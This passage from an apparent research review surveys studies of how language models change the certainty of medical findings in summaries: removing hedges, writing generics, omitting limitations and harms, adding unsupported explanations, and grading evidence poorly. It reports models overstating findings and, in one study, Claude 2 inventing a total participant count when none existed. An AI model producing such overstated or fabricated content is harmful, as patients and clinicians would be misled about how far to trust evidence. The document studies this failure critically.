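Newer models have superseded all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. The closest thing to a replication is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures certainty directly. Models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A judge model then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which, and assessed whether one expressed more certainty. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded opposite verdicts as a tie.

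To check the judge, the researchers asked 129 people to compare 240 of the same pairs. They agreed only weakly with each other. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with their average view, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The verdicts are therefore reasonable for measuring overall patterns but less reliable for any one sentence.

Five mostly small models did all the tasks. When they paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of sentences. When they simplified radiology sentences for patients, they changed 13% to 27%. The researchers also ran larger models on two of the tasks, rewriting science as a news story and paraphrasing radiology:

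| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it more often when writing news. The models differed far more on news than on radiology. Claude does not stand out as the safe choice it seemed to be in 2025, although the two studies measured different things.

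Belem and colleagues also tested the five models on whole documents. Across 500 academic abstracts, the models raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims they kept, and did so at least three times as often as they lowered it. In radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty in either direction. These figures are provisional because nobody has yet checked the judge against human readers on whole documents.

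The two studies disagree about temperature. Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty became 9% to 20% more common at temperature 0, and most of the extra changes made the text more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee had earlier found far fewer generalised conclusions at that setting. The results could both be right, since a model might keep the past tense more often at temperature 0 while also dropping more hedges. The studies also used different models and compared temperature 0 with different settings. Belem and colleagues' result is more relevant to preserving certainty, and it does not support the advice to lower the temperature.

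Certainty can also increase each time a model rewrites a text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence once, the result was more certain than the original in 20% of cases. After it had paraphrased its own output five times, the result was more certain in 40% of cases. For the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found an even stronger tendency with diagnoses. In 1,200 hospital documents, they marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "no evidence of" applied to a condition. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. The rewrites omitted more than half of the conditions. Among those that remained, the models kept the original level of uncertainty for only 34% to 39% and stated 43% to 45% as definite.

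This study ran at temperature 0, and the problem still occurred. Automated rules picked out the phrases, and reviewers found about 82% of a sample correct, so the percentages contain some error. The study concerns a doctor's doubt about one patient's diagnosis, whereas a GRADE rating concerns the evidence for a treatment's effect. Still, the failure is the same as dropping "may" from the sentence about probiotics.

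### How people and models read generics

A generic is harmful only if readers take more from it than the evidence supports. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for how widely it applied and how credible it was. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each.

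Overall, generics seemed to apply more widely than past-tense sentences, by 0.36 points, and hedged sentences, by 0.30 points. Past-tense sentences were rated very slightly more credible than generics, and hedged sentences slightly less credible than generics. Biomedical researchers rated how widely generics apply about half a point lower than laypeople did. Both models rated it higher than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 also rated the credibility of generics one point higher than laypeople did.

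Experts may therefore write a generic statement without realising how broadly patients will read it. Using the past tense may not prevent this, because laypeople also thought past-tense findings applied more widely than experts did. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference in how widely readers applied generic and past-tense health headlines, though they saw headlines with "some" as slightly less general. If tense matters this little to lay readers, many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in 2025 would make little difference to them.

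Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the generic wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of runs, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the humans.

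The human preference makes sense for the single study described in the question. It would be wrong for a review with high-certainty evidence, because GRADE uses "the evidence suggests" for low certainty. A model that always followed the majority preference would understate the best-supported findings.

The study is correlational, so these ratings don't prove that models write generics because they rate them as credible. Fifty runs of one model are also not equivalent to 50 different people, and the participants saw each sentence without any context.

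### Why models overstate findings

A common explanation is that training rewards decisive answers. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to drop hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies in which models favoured decisive language. In one, models reported average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

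Some direct evidence for this effect comes from question answering. Belem and colleagues cite a comparison of models at different stages of training, in which the preference for confident wording emerged after human feedback. None of these studies made the same comparison for rewriting, so the explanation remains untested for that task. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, broadened conclusions less than the other new models. That is weak evidence, because it is only one model and its preview status doesn't show how much feedback training it had received. A general reward for decisiveness also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 tends to make news stories less certain.

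Brevity might also explain the changes in certainty, because hedges are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues compared texts of matched length and found that length did not fully explain the changes. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about health. Summarising reduced the overall rate of hedges, but the loss was in conversational hedges. The rate of formal hedges, which are closer to GRADE's "may", rose.

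The effect of plain language on how well models preserve certainty seems to depend on the task. In the study by Du and colleagues, models kept the right level of uncertainty more often in short summaries for clinicians (43% to 46%) than in plain-language versions for patients (34% to 39%). However, four of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested changed certainty less often when simplifying radiology sentences than when paraphrasing them.

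The effect of press-release and news style is better tested. When Belem and colleagues asked for a *New York Times* style instead of a paraphrase, all five models changed certainty more often, by 5 to 27 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which state findings without a hedge. But style can't be the whole explanation, because the models also changed certainty in ordinary paraphrases. Journalists' own stories about the same findings changed certainty in 24% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, although the journalists were not doing the same task.

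A faithful summary of an abstract can overstate a paper's findings if the abstract already does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher.

Belem and colleagues found almost no correlation between whether a model already treats a claim as true and whether it strengthens that claim. Random word choice is not the cause either, since the problem persists at temperature 0. Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified 78% of phrases by their level of uncertainty, far more than it preserved when rewriting, so a failure to recognise hedges does not fully explain the problem.

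Nobody has explained why the accuracy prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but they did not test whether anything similar happens in a model.

### Hedging findings that are well supported

Adding "may" to a high-certainty finding is also an error, but most of these studies were unlikely to detect it. Zhang and colleagues had no label for a claim weaker than its quotation. Du and colleagues measured excess hedging and found it in only 1% to 2% of the conditions that models kept. However, their documents were marked only for denials and various degrees of doubt, not for firm diagnoses such as "the patient has pneumonia", so the study could not show how often models weaken firm diagnoses.

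Peters and Chin-Yee counted conclusions that became narrower as well as broader. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. Only 20 of the abstracts could become narrower, while 80 could become broader, but ChatGPT-4o still broadened 60% of those it could and narrowed only 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%. With the accuracy prompt, it broadened fewer (10%) but narrowed slightly more (20%). These numbers are small, and a narrower conclusion often differs from the original only in using the past tense.

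The best evidence of understatement comes from Belem and colleagues, who sorted the original sentences by how certain they sounded. For scientific findings, four of the five models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident sentences and raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least confident ones, so overstatement was more common. In radiology, every model except LLaMA 3.3 weakened fewer than 16% of confident sentences. LLaMA 3.3 weakened confident sentences at least as often as it strengthened uncertain ones.

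The same models often removed hedges from other sentences, so they were not simply hedging everything. These results also don't show how models treat well-supported medical evidence, because a sentence can sound confident even when the evidence behind it is weak. None of these studies tested this directly by starting from findings that reviewers had rated as high certainty, such as the conclusion that iron supplements do not cause extra cases of malaria, and counting how often a model changed "do not" to "may not".

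## Missing limitations and unsupported additions

A summary can mislead readers about certainty even when every sentence in it is true. Consider the trials of probiotics again:

> In four trials with 624 children over five, 11.2% of those who did not take probiotics had diarrhoea, compared with 9% of those who did.

The numbers are correct and the sentence makes no claim beyond the trials. But it leaves out the reviewers' reasons for low certainty, the wide confidence interval and the many children who dropped out, so many readers will conclude that probiotics work.

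Leaving out the comparator or a harm can mislead in the same way. In rural China, 29% of people offered free cataract surgery had it, but readers can't tell whether the price mattered unless they also know that the figure was 15% in the low-cost group. A parent who reads only that antibiotics reduce ear pain doesn't learn about their probable side effects.

Most omissions from a summary are harmless. When a review has GRADE ratings, a writer can leave out the reasons for low certainty and still show that it is low by using the word "may". A single trial normally has no GRADE rating, so its limitations are often the only sign of how far to trust the result.

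A limitation can go missing because the model dropped it or because it was never in the abstract the model worked from. Models also add explanations from outside the source, which can make a finding seem better supported than it is. To tell these problems apart, an editor has to compare the summary with the text the model received, and then compare that text with the full paper.

### What models leave out

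*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early and detailed study of these errors. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, all long since superseded, each wrote plain language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomised trials. Two senior medical students scored how well the 345 summaries described the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (PICO). A score of 4 meant the description was accurate, 3 that it was vague or slightly inaccurate, 2 that it was severely inaccurate or incomplete, and 1 that the element was missing. The students used a similar scale for the direction of the evidence, which is whether one treatment did better and, if so, which. They also marked any information the model had added and judged whether it was correct.

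| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Summaries with at least one false addition | 7% | 31% | 38% |
| Reading level compared with the abstract, in US school grades | 0.6 harder | 2.9 easier | 2.9 easier |
| Word overlap with the abstract (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

GPT-4 described interventions (3.52) and outcomes (3.56) better than populations (3.12), comparators (3.20) and the direction of the evidence (3.25). In one trial, participants received either general advice on healthy eating or personalised advice, which for some included a test for a gene linked to heart health and the need for the vitamin folate. GPT-4 wrote that people with the risk gene ate no more folate than people without it, and that knowing about the gene did not make people eat more healthily. It did not mention the group that received general advice,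 so a reader cannot tell what the trial compared.

Alpaca scored highest for accuracy because it simplified least. It mostly deleted parts of the abstract and copied the rest, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Its summaries were half as long as the abstracts but slightly harder to read. Scoring accuracy alone therefore favours a model that barely simplifies the text.

The scores are also a weak measure of how well the summaries preserved the certainty of the evidence. The students had no item for limitations, so a summary could score 4 on every item even if it omitted that many patients left a trial early. When both students scored the same summaries, they agreed only moderately on the direction of the evidence (kappa = 0.47).

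Ovelman and colleagues did look for missing evidence in their study of Claude 2, published the same year. They compared each of the ten summaries with the executive summary that Claude had received:

| | No errors or omissions | One to three, all minor | More than three, or a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key evidence points included | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| PICO elements correct | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Results correct | 3 | 4 | 3 |

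The researchers counted omissions of key evidence points but did not grade these omissions as minor or major. One assessor scored each summary and a second checked the scores.

One summary of a vaccine safety review merged the findings for separate vaccines into a statement about "vaccines routinely given to children". This kind of omission is a particular problem for conveying certainty, because the evidence may be strong for one vaccine and weak for another, and no single qualifier would be right for both.

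All three summaries in the group that did worst on results contained an invented total number of participants. The executive summaries gave no total. Claude's first drafts were short, so the researchers asked for more detail, including the number of patients if it was missing. Claude supplied a number instead of saying there wasn't one. Readers may take the number of participants as a sign of how solid the evidence is, so an invented total can affect how certain a finding seems.

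Much of the newer work on omission concerns patients' records, not research findings. Martínez, Sánchez-Gómez and Moreno, at the Carlos III University of Madrid (UC3M), tested four families of small language models on 50 Spanish medical reports, using 150 plain-language versions by experts to train and evaluate the models. According to UC3M's *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos y mejorar la comunicación* (2026), all four families removed clinical details that patients needed to know. They also invented or altered facts, and some of their text was incoherent. The largest model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

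*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that searches for omissions in model-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. When GPT-5-mini searched in a more conventional set-up, both confirmed an omission in only 12. A check that finds nothing missing is therefore weak evidence that a summary is complete.

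These studies show that models omit important details, but not how often they omit a trial's limitations. A missing diagnosis is also easier to recognise as an error than a missing sentence about patients who dropped out.

Models can also omit harms. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* found that 6 of 50 answers about rectal prolapse lacked information that could affect a patient's decisions, including the risks of surgical mesh, such as infection and erosion. The models were answering questions rather than summarising a paper, but in either case readers cannot tell from a fluent text that something is missing.

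### What the abstract has already left out

Even a faithful summary of an abstract will repeat any spin in it. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by emphasising a favourable secondary outcome when the main one showed no significant difference. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that spin appears in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not significant.

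For example, one trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. Its abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B and that the results slightly favoured A. For a 2014 study of spin, other researchers rewrote the abstract neutrally and concluded that A was not more effective. They also added two results missing from the original. The time until treatment failed did not differ significantly, and 35.4% of patients on A had died compared with 33.5% on B. A model given only the original abstract could not have reported either result.

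Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 such pairs of cancer abstracts, one version with spin and one without, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than 0.71 points, the increase among human experts in the 2014 study.

The models then summarized both versions for a fifth-grader (about ten years old). Three models that saw only these summaries rated the treatments' benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, so the spin had survived the simplification. These raters were easily swayed by spin, and human readers might be affected less. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

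Even abstracts without outright spin tend to be worded more strongly than the papers they describe. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (May 2026), Mike Thelwall had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals on how strongly they stated their main result, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion had the lowest average rating in all but the two journals in the humanities and social sciences. In *Healthcare*, the journal closest to clinical research, the claims were strongest in the abstract.

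Thelwall infers that a model that relies on abstracts may sound too certain. That is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The model had access to the whole article when it rated each section, and it wrote no summaries. The study also did not compare the model's ratings with those of human readers.

Giving the model the full paper supplies the limitations that authors usually discuss at length there, but it may make the summary worse overall. *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) found that two models wrote better lay summaries overall from abstracts than from whole articles. Each model had only about a billion parameters, and one set of articles averaged 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 217 for their abstracts. Larger models may handle long texts better.

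The scoring also favoured abstracts. Automatic measures of factual consistency check whether the statements in a summary agree with its source, so they don't penalise a summary for omitting a limitation, whether or not the source contained it. The result therefore doesn't show that an abstract is enough to convey the certainty of the evidence.

### Explanations from outside the source

Plain language often requires additions. In the summaries that Joseph and colleagues studied, GPT-4 explained that whiplash is an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, and Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth", neither of which was a problem. But Llama-2 also turned the aim of one study into a finding. The abstract stated that researchers aimed to find out whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, and Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes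 from causing weak bones".

GPT-4 made a subtler mistake with a trial of injections for knee arthritis. The abstract concluded that morphine was possibly a better option than a steroid because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 kept this uncertainty by using "might", but then added that if "granny or grandpa" had arthritis pain, a morphine injection could help them better. This addition suggests better pain relief rather than fewer side effects, although the trial found the two drugs equally effective against pain.

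A true addition can also make a finding seem more certain. Suppose a model writes that probiotics may reduce diarrhoea "by restoring the healthy bacteria that antibiotics destroy". The sentence keeps "may", but it adds a plausible mechanism that did not come from the trials. The mechanism gives readers a reason to believe the claim and can make weak evidence seem stronger, although it does not change the reviewers' rating.

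Newer models still add unsupported claims even when instructed not to. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the registry records of 200 trials and asked for summaries for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts prohibited outside information and instructed the models to acknowledge missing data. A single annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had by far the worst average, at 1.55, followed by numerical accuracy at 2.29. The balance between positive and negative findings averaged 2.71. With one annotator and so few texts, the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

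Williams also tested an automatic check that estimates whether each sentence follows from the trial record. Its scores barely correlated with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams suggests that a plausible addition can pass such a check if it contradicts nothing in the record.

In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) assessed simplified claims separately from added explanations. GPT-5.2 wrote plain language summaries of Cochrane abstracts, and 97.6% of the claims it had simplified from the abstracts were faithful to them. To check each explanation the model had added, the researchers retrieved five excerpts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The excerpts supported only 64.2% of the explanations. That share fell to about 50% when the model also received a profile of the reader and tailored the summary to it.

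A claim without support in five excerpts may still be true, and GPT-5.2 was both the writer and the judge, although medical annotators checked a sample of its verdicts. Still, the size of the gap suggests that editors should scrutinize sentences with no counterpart in the source more closely than those that paraphrase it.

### Reading level and completeness

Health agencies often ask for patient materials at a sixth- to eighth-grade level, which corresponds to ages of about 11 to 14. Writers usually check this with a formula. The most common is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

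> grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Other formulas also give better scores to short sentences but measure difficult words differently. SMOG and Gunning Fog count words of three or more syllables, the Automated Readability Index counts characters, and Dale-Chall counts words that are not on a list of 3,000 familiar ones. None of them measures whether the text is complete or whether anyone understands it.

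It might seem that qualifiers and limitations must raise the grade, but that depends on how the writer words them. These are the Flesch-Kincaid grades for versions of the sentence about probiotics:

| Version | Grade |
|---|---|
| Probiotics reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. | 14.7 |
| Probiotics **may** reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. | 14.0 |
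| Probiotics **probably** reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. | 15.8 |
| Probiotics may reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. **Many children dropped out of the trials.** | 10.1 |

Adding "may" lowers the grade because the short word reduces the average number of syllables per word, which more than offsets the longer sentence. Adding "probably" raises it. A writer who wants a lower grade could delete "probably", overstating the certainty, or change it to "may", understating it. Adding the limitation as a separate short sentence lowers the grade by almost four. Under this formula, at least, a full account of the evidence can still get a low grade.

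Models tend to simplify text by cutting it. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) told two mid-sized models to rewrite medical abstracts sentence by sentence, adding explanations where needed and not summarising. The models still shortened the texts by about 16%, whereas human experts lengthened them by 9%. The models' versions scored as easier to read than the experts' on Flesch-Kincaid (grade 11.7 compared with 12.7) but harder on Dale-Chall (12.4 compared with 9.4), so a claim that a model writes more readably than people can depend on which formula is used.

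Training a model to produce readable text can make the losses worse. *RephQA* (2025) rewarded models for readability, and their answers became simpler but often less accurate. One answer about cholesterol drugs kept the word "statins" but merged the other drug classes into one vague sentence.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from *The ethics of simplification*, in which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 500 radiology reports, again from patients' records, at each of 17 grade levels. Accuracy was stable from grade 13 down to grade 11 and fell significantly at lower grades. At grade 7, 20% of the reports contained inaccuracies that could have changed a patient's treatment, mainly because the model omitted something, converted a term wrongly or generalised too far.

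Other studies did not find that plain wording made answers less complete. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, experts rated leaflets that three chatbots wrote about uncommon eye conditions. Asking for a seventh-grade reading level made no significant difference to accuracy or completeness, though the experts often noted that these versions left out long-term monitoring. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports that Gemini gave the most readable answers about back surgery and the least complete ones. However, readability and completeness were unrelated across individual answers, so Gemini's answers may have been less complete because of differences between the models rather than because of plain wording.

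The results may conflict because the tasks differed. The chatbots wrote about eye conditions and back surgery from general knowledge, so they could choose points that were easy to explain. A model that rewrites a radiology report has to deal with whatever the report contains, and summarizing a trial is more like that task.

None of these studies counted how many qualifiers remain at each grade level, so we don't know how asking for a grade 6 reading level affects the use of "may" and "probably". Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed when models simplified radiology sentences for patients, but their prompt asked for simple language without specifying a grade level.

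Models may also leave out more for some readers even when no one asks for a lower reading level. *MIRA* (2026) tested five models in English and Chinese. When a user showed signs of low health literacy, every model was slightly more likely to simplify its answer so much that it left out useful information.

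## Whether models can judge the strength of evidence

If a summary doesn't say how certain a finding is, the model may have dropped the rating, or the source may never have had one. When a patient pastes in a Cochrane review, the model only has to carry over the reviewers' rating, for example by turning "low-certainty evidence" into "may". The report of a single trial usually has no such rating, so a model that writes "probably" when summarizing one is supplying its own.

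Supplying a rating is much harder, and not only for a model. An expert who had nothing but a trial report could check for only some of the problems that lower a GRADE rating:

| Problem | What one trial report reveals |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Most of what a rater needs, if the report describes the methods fully |
| Imprecision | The trial's own confidence interval, but not the combined one |
| Indirectness | Who took part and what the researchers measured, but not what the reader wants to know |
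| Inconsistency | Nothing, because it takes at least two studies |
| Publication bias | Almost nothing |

The certainty rating also depends on the reader's question. Ramke and colleagues lowered their rating by one level because their trial of free cataract surgery came only from rural China, but a reader who asked only about rural China would have no reason to lower it. The same report can therefore justify different ratings for different readers, and a chatbot can't reliably choose between them without the reader's question.

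### Stated grades and internal signals

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models can grade the evidence behind a claim and whether a model's internal state contains information about the grade that is missing from its answer.

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short claims from six public sources. Four of the sources included some measure of the strength of the evidence, and Tayebi Arasteh converted these measures to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low. This produced 20,611 graded claims, for example that a certain service benefits a certain group of people.

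Next, 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, processed the claims. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the end of each claim and fitted a linear estimator to them. The estimator multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each grade. It then converts the four scores into probabilities and picks the most probable grade:

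> probability of a grade = e^(score for that grade) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all four grades)

The weights came from 14,425 claims with known grades, and the test used 3,093 others. The models themselves did not change.

Separately, Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to rate the evidence for the test claims by answering with one of the four grades. Six of the 22 models gave no usable answers without examples, because they ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade. The comparison leaves them out. These are the median results, with two simple strategies for reference:

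| Method | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% |
| Estimator reading the activations | 47% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Grade stated by the model, no examples | 22% |
| Grade stated by the model, eight examples | 22% |

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. But almost half of the test claims had the grade "low", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the estimator. (The study would have excluded a model that did this, for repeating itself.)

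A better measure pairs a claim that has a given grade with one that doesn't, and counts how often the estimator assigns a higher probability of that grade to the claim that has it. The estimator did this 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The stated grades were almost uncorrelated with the true labels (−0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them), while the estimator's correlation was 0.34.

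The grades the models gave also depended on the prompt. The models typically beat the estimator only on claims with moderate evidence when the prompt had no examples, and they beat it only on claims with high-grade evidence when it did. Tayebi Arasteh attributes this to the models defaulting to particular labels.

### What the estimator detected

A simpler program that ignored the models and used only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 79% on the measure where the estimator scored 72%. Adding the activations to this program did not improve its score for any of the 22 models. The signal therefore came largely from the wording of the claims. Hedges were only part of this, since the estimator easily beat a program that used only each claim's length, its number of hedges and how rare its words were. But a claim's vocabulary also indicates its topic and source, and both were closely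 tied to the grade in this collection.

If the estimator measured the strength of evidence, it should also work on claims that experts graded under a system it wasn't trained on. When Tayebi Arasteh trained it on two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third, it scored 52%, which is about chance. On medical topics missing from its training, its scores ranged from 39% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims all had the same source, so the estimator was probably recognising the source. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best results, which would be odd if the signal reflected medical understanding.

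Another control tested whether the estimator was detecting a claim's truth instead of its grade. Tayebi Arasteh built a set of claims in which truth and grade were unrelated, and the signal for grade then predicted truth no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the low-grade claims in that set came from one source with a standard sentence pattern and the high-grade claims came from others. The estimator could again have been detecting little more than the source.

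Another problem is that none of the labels is a GRADE rating. About 96% came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically collects trial reports and scores their risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this score and labelled roughly the best quarter moderate, the middle half low and the worst quarter very low. A label shows how a trial compares with other trials, not how confident anyone should be in its result. The estimator could learn this scheme from thousands of examples, whereas the models had at most eight and no explanation that "moderate" meant the best quarter.

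Most claims labeled "high" were about standard practices that a trial later overturned. The label reflected how well supported the claims had seemed before the trial, so a model that answered "very low" because of the reversal would have been marked wrong. Only 77 test claims had this label, too few to change the overall result much.

The models also received each claim without the studies behind it. No reviewer could rate certainty from the claim alone, and "cannot tell" was not a permitted answer.

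The study gives good reason not to trust these models to grade the evidence for an isolated claim, but it does not show that they contain an accurate rating that only needs to be extracted. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal is shallow and that better prompts or light training might improve the stated grades. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, and the study did not include the commercial models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the 22% figure may not apply to the chatbots most patients use.

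Whether a model can judge the strength of evidence matters little when it summarizes reviews that already rate their evidence. It can copy "low certainty" from a table without judging the evidence, and dropping a "may" is a rewriting error. But editors shouldn't let a model fill in a missing rating or change one that reviewers have made.

### Ratings based on the full studies

A fairer test is to give the model the studies. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several language-model agents help experts update clinical guidelines. They tested it on 12 questions from eye-care guidelines by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. The agents rated the evidence using GRADE, and a specialist checked the ratings where the agents disagreed.

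The final certainty ratings matched NICE's in 86% of cases. Agreement was highest for imprecision (92%), which depends mostly on numbers, and lowest for risk of bias (83%). On 20 further questions from four other specialties, the final ratings matched in 82% of cases.

A single agent running on GPT-4.1, with no specialist, matched NICE's certainty rating only 69% of the time. At that rate, about three findings in ten would have the wrong level, which could turn "may" into "probably" or the reverse. Many of the errors involved information missing from a trial report. For example, researchers often use sealed envelopes to hide which treatment the next patient will get. The agent tended to rate the risk of bias as low when a report used the word "sealed", whereas the experts noticed that the report left out details they needed.

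The gap between 86% and 69% may not be due to the specialist alone, because the single-agent version also lacked the second agent and the automatic check for disagreements. Both figures could be too high if the models had seen NICE's published ratings in training. Lin and colleagues ran the system on six guideline questions from after the models' training cutoff, but it selected slightly different studies than NICE did, so they did not report how well its certainty ratings matched NICE's.

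Most other research covers only risk of bias, usually assessed with RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials. Reviewers answer signalling questions about five areas, such as missing data, and the tool's rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

Human reviewers often disagree when they use RoB 2, which makes a model's score hard to interpret. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, gave ChatGPT-o3 the full reports of 50 trials. Its overall rating matched a human panel's for 46% of the trials, and the panel's rating matched the one in the published reviews for only 54%.

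ChatGPT-o3 also rated the most trials as high risk, with 17 compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the review authors. Only 5 of its 17 were among the panel's 11, so it was not good at finding flawed trials despite rating so many as high risk. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, an earlier test, reports a similar result. The model's overall agreement was better than some pairs of human reviewers achieve, but clearly below the about 80% that the best pairs reach.

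A model can misjudge a study even when it has the full text. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini-high assess 29 trials twice. In the first assessment, the model caught an average of 61% of the areas in which Cochrane reviewers had raised concerns, and in the second it caught 53%. In about three-quarters of all disagreements, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but interpreted them differently.

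Some errors arise at the last step, when a model combines its own answers into an overall rating. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with human reviewers on 83% of signalling questions but on only 65% to 70% of overall ratings. They then applied the risk-of-bias tool's rules to Claude's answers instead of asking Claude for the overall rating. In one group of 20 trials, agreement on the overall rating rose from 70% to 90%. However, the reviewers had rated every trial in that group as high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have scored 100%. In the other group, agreement rose by at most five percentage points.

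The GRADE Working Group also relies on explicit rules. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe GRADErater in *AI-enabled GRADE* as an official tool that applies decision rules based on GRADE guidance, under human oversight. They were still evaluating the first version and planned to add generative AI later. Such tools are generally at an early stage. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026) reviewed studies published up to February 2025 and identified 12 tools for judging the quality of evidence, half of them experimental.

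Someone has to make decisions before even a good tool can rate the evidence. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists some of them, including the exact question, the source for patients' baseline risk, the threshold for the rating and the smallest difference that matters for each outcome. The choice of threshold alone can change the rating, as with the invented heart drug. A patient who pastes a trial report into a chatbot and asks what it means has made none of these decisions.

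### Choosing words for uncertainty

A model that has a measure of uncertainty must still put it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models on this with simulated predictions of events such as floods and cancer, each consisting of 100 estimates of the event's probability. For each prediction, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

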